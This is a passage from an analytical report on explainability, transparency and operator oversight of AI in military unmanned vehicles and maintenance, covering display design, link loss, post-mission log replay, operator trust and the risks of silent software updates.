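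There is less evidence from Europe. The TAID Working Group described nine defence use cases for the European Defence Agency in 2025. None concerns spare parts or maintenance, and the closest is refuelling aircraft in flight. The nine are only examples, so European forces may well use AI for spare parts or maintenance, but none of the cases describes a European test comparable to those on the USS *Mason*.

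The US services report large benefits. The Army says that predictive maintenance helped it avoid four serious aircraft accidents. The Navy credits a tool introduced in 2019 with a drop of about 80 per cent in episodes in which aircrew suffered from lack of oxygen or pressure changes. However, Army aviation officials acknowledged that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance caused improvements in readiness.

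The services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations by January 2026, according to GAO's online record. Six of the seven still open are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor the results. The Navy has a dashboard and annual reporting, with measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour. These can show whether aircraft need less repair, but not whether mechanics followed the software's prompts. In 2022 the Air Force proposed tracking how many parts maintainers remove because of a prompt. If it also recorded the prompts they rejected, their reasons, and what later happened to each part, it could tell sensible overrides from mistaken ones.

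## Unmanned systems: before, during and after a mission

The operator of an unmanned vehicle may have only seconds to read an explanation, while a maintenance planner can read one hours later. If the radio link fails, the operator will not receive the explanation. What an operator can usefully learn about the vehicle therefore differs before the mission, during it, and after the vehicle returns with its records.

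### What makes a vehicle AI-ready

The term "AI-ready" describes a vehicle that can take added or replacement AI functions, but it has no settled definition. One manufacturer might use it for a drone with a spare data port, and another for a drone that has already flown with three companies' software. So a buyer has to ask which functions the vehicle can take, who may install them, and which tests the force must repeat afterwards.

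*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study of autonomous weapons by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats autonomy as a function that engineers can add to a tank, ship or aircraft. Ukrainian companies add it with modules, which CSIS describes as a compact chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. The modules fit small drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and Ukrainian sources often call any unmanned vehicle autonomous, so an operator can't tell from that label whether a drone steers itself or needs her commands.

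Much of what an unmanned vehicle does is conventional control, which engineers can read. If the nose drops by two degrees, a formula sets how far the control surface moves. The added functions are where opacity usually enters:

| Function | What an operator might ask | Why the answer may be hard to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft level | Has a motor failed? | Usually it isn't, because engineers wrote the control rules |
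| Recognition | Why did it label this vehicle a tank? | The software learned from images |
| Navigation without satellite signals | How far off could its position be? | A learned model may match camera images to a map |
| Route planning | Why this valley? | The software weighs many costs, and may have learned some of them |
| Coordination of several vehicles | Why did two drones swap tasks? | The result depends on messages among all the vehicles |

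A route-planning program that searches a map for the shortest safe path is traceable if people set the danger of each square, but much less so if a neural network estimates the danger from pictures. The functions also rely on one another's output, so an autopilot will hold a steady course towards a place that the recognition software picked wrongly.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects the added functions to fail in ways already seen in self-driving cars. Software may detect an object that is not there, handle uncertainty badly, choose a poor plan, or contain a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. Operators may find these failures hard to anticipate. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that machine-learning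 errors can look nonsensical to people even though they follow from the way the models work. Operators therefore learn little about a drone's likely mistakes by considering which mistakes they would make themselves.

### Before launch: the drone and the tunnel

The tunnel-mapping drone in Holland Michel's study of predictability shows why an operator has to ask about the system and the setting separately. Suppose the drone follows three readable rules: it stays a metre from every wall, takes the leftmost unexplored passage, and turns back when its battery falls to 40 per cent. Anyone with an accurate map could trace its route in advance, but the force sent the drone because nobody has such a map. If each of ten passages may be open or blocked, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the route depends on which one the drone meets.

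The drone in this example behaves predictably in an unpredictable setting. The operator can't say where it will be after five minutes, but she can say that it will keep its distance from the walls and start back at 40 per cent.

If engineers replace the rule about the leftmost passage with a learned module that uses camera images to choose a passage, the drone might avoid one because wet rock reflects its lamp. Even someone with a complete map could not have foreseen that, so the system itself would be less predictable.

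A force can test whether uncertainty about a drone's behaviour comes from its software or its setting by flying it repeatedly through one mock tunnel. If the route changes, either the software responds inconsistently or an unnoticed difference between flights, such as a draught, is affecting it. A constant route is weaker evidence, because the drone may avoid a patch of wet rock every time and still surprise its operator in the next tunnel. Testers should therefore also ask operators to write down the route they expect before each flight through a new tunnel, sometimes with a map and sometimes without. If they forecast well with the map and badly without it, the uncertainty comes mostly from the setting.

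The remedies differ too. Improving the software will not reveal a flooded passage, but a commander can limit the flight to 20 minutes and keep soldiers out of the drone's way. If the learned module is the problem, training the module further on wet rock will help much more than scouting the tunnel first. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) announced Holland Michel's study and pointed to significant ambiguity about what "predictable" means for an intelligent system. A supplier who calls a drone predictable may only mean that it behaved consistently on his test range.

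Older automatic weapons avoid much of this difficulty because they stay in one place. PAX observes that early air-defence systems such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx work from a static position, which restricts where they operate. A drone flies into new surroundings on every mission, so someone has to turn its test results into limits that an operator can apply.

A fictional case written by the TAID Working Group for the European Defence Agency in May 2025 illustrates such limits. An experienced drone operator is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. This is her third time in the field with a drone that can track a vehicle and complete the attack by itself if it loses contact with her. Its software cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, because both sides use similar equipment and the drone has little processing power. She therefore makes sure the autonomous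 mode is off while she flies over her own troops, where jamming often breaks the link.

She needs to know that limit before take-off, and she would learn nothing more about it from an explanation of each recognition. The working group lists other questions that training should answer, and many of the answers fit on a single card. If the software loses its target, does it search for the same vehicle or pick another? How well does it work in dust or poor light?

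The card also has to state the conditions. CSIS reports that recognition software in Ukraine once worked at about 300 metres and now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, or up to two in optimal conditions. An operator told only the two-kilometre figure will expect the drone to find its target at twice its average combat range.

Regulators have similar reasons to prefer limits on what a drone does. *Navigating the black box* (Hernandez, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a review of drone governance, finds that rules work poorly when they depend on understanding a system's inner workings. An inspector can check whether a drone stayed inside a permitted area without knowing how it found its way, but that check would not catch a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle inside the area.

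### During the mission: aim, reasons and outcome

Once the vehicle is moving, the operator has to keep up with it. The most developed account of what its screen should show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model, known as SAT, adapts a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. For a drone that leaves its route, the three levels might look like this:

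| Level | What the interface provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Returning by the northern valley |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | Storm on the direct route, battery at 38 per cent |
| 3 | Projected results and their uncertainty | Home at 14:20 with 5 to 13 per cent battery left |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't require all of theirs. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. The operator would read that the drone is returning through the valley with at least 5 per cent battery, and could read about the storm later. This supports the view that foreseeing a vehicle's behaviour can matter more than knowing the reasons for it, although Chen and colleagues clearly want the reasons to be available.

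Puscas makes a related distinction between display transparency, which helps someone follow a system in real time, and explainability, by which she means explaining what a machine has already done. She considers display transparency arguably more valuable during an operation. The second level of the SAT model does not fit this distinction neatly, because it gives reasons while the operator can still act on them.

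Mercado and colleagues tested the model with several vehicles at once in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For every mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant used all three versions of the display: one with basic information, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added its projections.

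Participants performed better as transparency increased. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not rise, although earlier research had found that both increased with transparency. Participants in other US Army simulations, including one with a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, also performed better with more transparent agents.

These results are more favourable to explanations than those of most experiments on accuracy in other fields, perhaps partly because of the task. Participants compared two prepared plans, so anyone who recognised the first as a mistake already had a replacement. An operator whose drone is heading for a power line has to come up with one herself.

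Chen and colleagues allow for this in a table of possible outcomes. Besides the familiar cases of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice, it has a row for an operator who rightly rejects the agent's action and then does something else that is also wrong. The earlier calculation of when overrides improve accuracy left that row out. Let *c* be the chance that her replacement for a wrong action is right. With *p*, *h* and *f* as before, overriding helps only when

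$$\frac{hc}{f}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If software is right 90 per cent of the time and an operator's replacement actions always work, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong action as a right one for her overrides to improve results. If only half of her replacements work, she must be more than 18 times as likely. A display that offers a workable second plan may therefore help her as much as one that explains the first.

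The rise in trust also needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because people who learn more about an unreliable system should trust it less. In Mercado's study, performance improved along with trust, so participants were at least not blindly following the agent into worse decisions.

### Getting it onto the screen

More information normally means more to read. Chen and colleagues recommend having the software calculate projections for the operator and show them graphically where possible. The size of an icon might show how soon a vehicle can reach its target, and its opacity how well equipped the vehicle is for the job. People interpret such graphics faster when they already know the symbols, which is another reason to train with the display.

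A percentage alone may not help the operator. Puscas asks what someone should do with an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate, and whether the screen should show it as 13 per cent uncertainty instead. For a moving drone, a shaded area on the map could show where it might be in one minute, so the operator could see at once whether any of that area lies over her own troops. Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over control.

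*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) pairs explainability with "tellability", the ability of people to give a machine facts it lacks. The paper considers small teams at the edge of a network, with little bandwidth and unfamiliar local sensors. If a ground vehicle plans to cross a bridge that collapsed an hour ago, its operator needs a quick way to mark the bridge as impassable and get a new route. Reading why the software chose the bridge would do little to help her, though an explanation would be useful if it stopped her from marking the wrong one.

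### Thirty seconds or fifteen

Whether she can use any of this depends on how many vehicles she controls. Say that each vehicle needs one decision every two minutes. If *N* is the number of vehicles, the average time she has for each decision is 120/*N* seconds:

| Vehicles | Seconds per decision | Left after a 20-second explanation | Left after a 5-second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
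| 6 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 8 | 15 | None, and 5 seconds short | 10 |

An operator with four vehicles has time to read a 20-second explanation. With six, reading it takes all the time she has, and with eight, she doesn't have enough. The same explanation may be accurate and well written, and may even improve decisions in a laboratory with one vehicle, but an operator with eight would fall further behind with each explanation she read.

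The table overstates the time the operator has for each decision, because it assumes that she does nothing else. Puscas describes studies in which operators on reconnaissance missions wanted to "fly the camera", meaning to point it at what interested them and let the aircraft fly itself. If watching the pictures takes half her time, four vehicles leave her 15 seconds per decision, the same as eight vehicles would if she did nothing else. An operator whose attention has drifted because nothing has gone wrong for an hour will also need time to work out what is happening. Puscas reports that people lose track of a system more easily as it becomes more reliable.

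Decisions also tend to arrive in bunches. Assume that requests from the four vehicles come at random, and that each takes 25 seconds, 20 to read and five to decide. She is then busy for a share *u* = 4 × 25/120, or 0.83, of the time. If she deals with requests in order and each takes *s* seconds, the average wait before she starts on one is

$$W=\frac{us}{2(1-u)}$$

which comes to about 63 seconds. A drone approaching a power line may not have that long. With a five-second explanation, each request takes ten seconds, *u* falls to 0.33 and the wait to 2.5 seconds. Even eight vehicles would then have an average wait of only ten seconds.

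A force could keep the long explanations but show fewer of them. If every decision takes five seconds and one in four comes with a 20-second explanation, the average is ten seconds, which fits within the 15 available for eight vehicles. The software must then correctly select which decisions to explain. Puscas mentions designs in which the system prompts the operator for input. Such prompts are useful if the software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, but they will not appear when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

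The force might also give her fewer vehicles or let the software handle more decisions without her. The second option moves her from in the loop to on the loop, and the explanations she no longer has time for during the mission are left for the debriefing.

### When the link fails

A display helps only if it receives the information the operator needs. In the TAID Working Group's case, the operator has an enemy carrier in view. A colleague has just flown an attack manually and lost the connection on the final approach. She can fly manually or switch on the autonomous mode, but the carriers are moving fast and raising dust that may degrade the software's performance. The interface shows which mode is active and prompts her to confirm the target, but it gives no estimate of how well the software will perform in dust.

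That estimate is what she most needs, and the working group says so. If *L* is the chance of losing the link on the approach, *m* her chance of hitting by hand when it holds, and *a* the software's chance of hitting, she should hand over when

$$a>(1-L)m$$

This counts a drone that loses its link under manual control as a miss. If she loses the link on half of her approaches and hits on 60 per cent of the rest, flying by hand succeeds 30 per cent of the time. She should use the software if it hits 70 per cent of the time in clear air, but not if dust reduces its hit rate to 20 per cent. Even if she were told that the software recognised the carrier by its outline, she would not know whether its hit rate was above or below 30 per cent.

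She switches it on. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the carrier, further away than she has seen before. From then on she cannot abort the attack, see whether the drone is continuing, or tell whether jamming, distance or a technical fault broke the link. Her teammate, watching through another drone overhead, tells her that the carrier has stopped. Before launch, commanders need to settle the rules of engagement and what the drone should do if it loses contact. The working group calls this preparation "human-before-the-loop".

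Forces accept this loss of oversight because autonomous navigation makes strikes more likely to succeed. CSIS reports that in Ukraine it raised the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, so that a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These estimates rest on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and Ukrainian forces count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as accurate enough. The estimates also don't measure how often a drone strikes the wrong thing. An operator in the European case might still have to fly by hand despite a high *a*, because a friendly vehicle was near the target and she wanted to be able to turn away.

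A weak link may still carry a short text when it can no longer carry video, so designers have to decide what the drone sends first. By the logic of the SAT model, the drone would start with its current aim and the expected result. It can store its reasons and send them once the connection improves.

### After the mission: logs and faults

After a mission, the time limit no longer applies and the system's reasons become more valuable. Puscas thinks that explanations at this stage can improve reviews and correct an operator's understanding of the system, which helps the operator on the next mission. But investigators can only explain what the vehicle recorded.

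Glare in the camera or a jammer on the far bank could have caused the reconnaissance drone to turn off course three times over a river at dusk. A log of the route would show the turns but not their cause. If the drone also recorded its camera images, satellite signal strength and the position its software calculated, investigators could tell the two causes apart. A jump in the calculated position while the picture stayed clear would point to the jammer. Investigators would also need the operator's commands, the active mode and the version number of each module, in case somebody had changed the software between flights.

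Investigators can then replay the flight by feeding the recorded inputs to the same version of the software on a test bench. If the software outputs the same turn command, they darken the glare in the images and run it again. If the turn disappears, glare is the likely cause, and test flights at noon and at dusk can confirm it. The replay tests a cause directly, whereas a heat map of the image would only suggest one. Replay is harder with software that can give different outputs for the same input, which is one of Cummings's objections to generative AI in weapons. A single replay without a turn would then prove little, so investigators would have to run many and compare how often the turn occurred with and without the glare.

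Explanation methods may also be at their weakest here. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who lead and coordinate the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that the explainability of object detection often degrades when the data differ from those used in training. Failures are likely to cluster in those conditions. A heat map that helped engineers interpret images from a sunny test range may mislead them about an image taken through smoke.

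Many drones do not return, so their onboard records are lost. The drone in the European case was destroyed when it hit the carrier, and its operator had another ready to fly at once. Investigators would have only what the drone transmitted before the link broke and what others saw. Drones that complete the whole flight by themselves and land, which CSIS describes as reusable, would leave more evidence.

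Investigators who rely only on the drones that return can misjudge how common a fault is. Suppose that 20 of 100 drones are lost, 15 of them because of a navigation fault, and that five of the 80 that return have the same fault in their logs. The recovered logs will show the fault in about 6 per cent of flights, although it affected 20 per cent of all flights. Investigators should count unexplained losses as possible faults until other evidence, such as a second drone's video, accounts for them.

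### What operators see, and whether they trust it

The display in the European case shows live video, the active mode and the tracked target. Ukraine's military increasingly requires unmanned systems to send data to a shared battlefield picture, such as the defence ministry's Delta system. This can show an operator where friendly and enemy forces are, which may help her catch a recognition error, much as the duty roster helped the analyst. However, it does not explain the software's output.

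CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. This share shows how far adoption had gone, but it is a poor measure of trust. Price, supply and the speed of procurement could all explain why it was so small, and operators may use a drone they distrust because jamming has made the alternative worse.

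Trust was a prominent subject in the US Air Force in September 2026. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a conference panel about defence against drones. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, argued that an airman has to trust the system when a mass of drones leaves only seconds to act. He wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them to start the system and then stay out of the loop. Explanations would then be of little use during an attack. Hiatt has a commercial interest in airmen trusting such systems, and Barrett gives no data on how much they do or whether they should.

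Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a risky target for a force, because an operator may be entirely comfortable with an autonomous mode and still rely on it too much, for example by switching it on in every dust cloud. A record of how appropriately she relies on it would be more informative.

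### An update behind an unchanged screen

Updates are especially hard to notice on an AI-ready vehicle, because engineers can replace the recognition module and leave the airframe, controls and screen unchanged. The operator presses the same button and sees the same box around the target, but the box now depends on a different model. The TAID Working Group warns that newer versions may behave differently and that operators will have to adjust their expectations through training.

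An increase in average accuracy can hide how much a module's behaviour has changed. For example, an old module might label 850 of 1,000 test images correctly and its replacement 880. The new module might have corrected 90 old errors and introduced 60 new ones. Accuracy has risen by only three percentage points, but what the operator learned about when to trust the software is out of date for 150 images. If the 60 new errors are mostly vehicles under camouflage nets, which the old module labelled reliably, she will trust the new module in cases where she should check it.

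Meanwhile, the interface can meet every formal requirement. Puscas quotes the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these features would alert the operator to the nets. Puscas also describes "habit transfer", in which people bring what they learned on an older interface to a new one. An unchanged screen encourages this. Preliminary studies of self-driving cars found a similar danger when drivers believed the car was more automated than it was at that moment.

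Forces have to keep updating the software. CSIS explains that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly, since Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys. But a force can choose when to update, for instance between operations instead of during one, and can keep the previous version ready in case the new one performs poorly.

Retesting is the first safeguard. Engineers can run both versions on recorded missions and list every case in which the outputs differ, which takes computer time but no flying. Test flights are much more expensive, especially for modules that fit many platforms. Four airframes, three cameras and two versions in service make 24 combinations. By the earlier calculation, it takes 299 flights without a failure to be reasonably sure that a combination fails less than once in 100 missions. Testing all 24 would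 take 7,176 flights, which would have to be repeated after the next update. Testers will have to fly the combinations most likely to behave differently and rely on recordings and simulation for the rest.

Their results then have to reach the operator. A useful notice might tell her that version 7 recognises vehicles better in snow but worse under nets, and no longer slows the aircraft before a turn. A notice that the new version is "3 per cent more accurate" would not prepare her for the nets. The screen should also show the version number, because a unit may have both versions in the air on the same day. Whoever writes the notice has to know which changes matter to operators, and a supplier who updates a module every week may not have asked them.

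Short training is easier to repeat. CSIS reports that soldiers in Ukraine learn to operate unmanned systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. A half-hour session after each monthly update would take a force with 3,000 operators 1,500 hours a month, far less than assigning a dedicated handler to every few drones. However, learning to operate a drone is easier than learning when it will fail. An instructor could show operators ten recorded situations, including several in which the old and new versions behave differently, and ask them to predict what the new one will do. Those who still predict the old version's behavior need more practice before they fly.

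Simulators are the obvious place for that practice. Defense News reported in July 2026 that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be key to building trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. But the simulator has to run the same software as the aircraft. If a squadron's simulator stays on version 6 after its aircraft have moved to version 7, training in it will strengthen expectations that the aircraft no longer meet.
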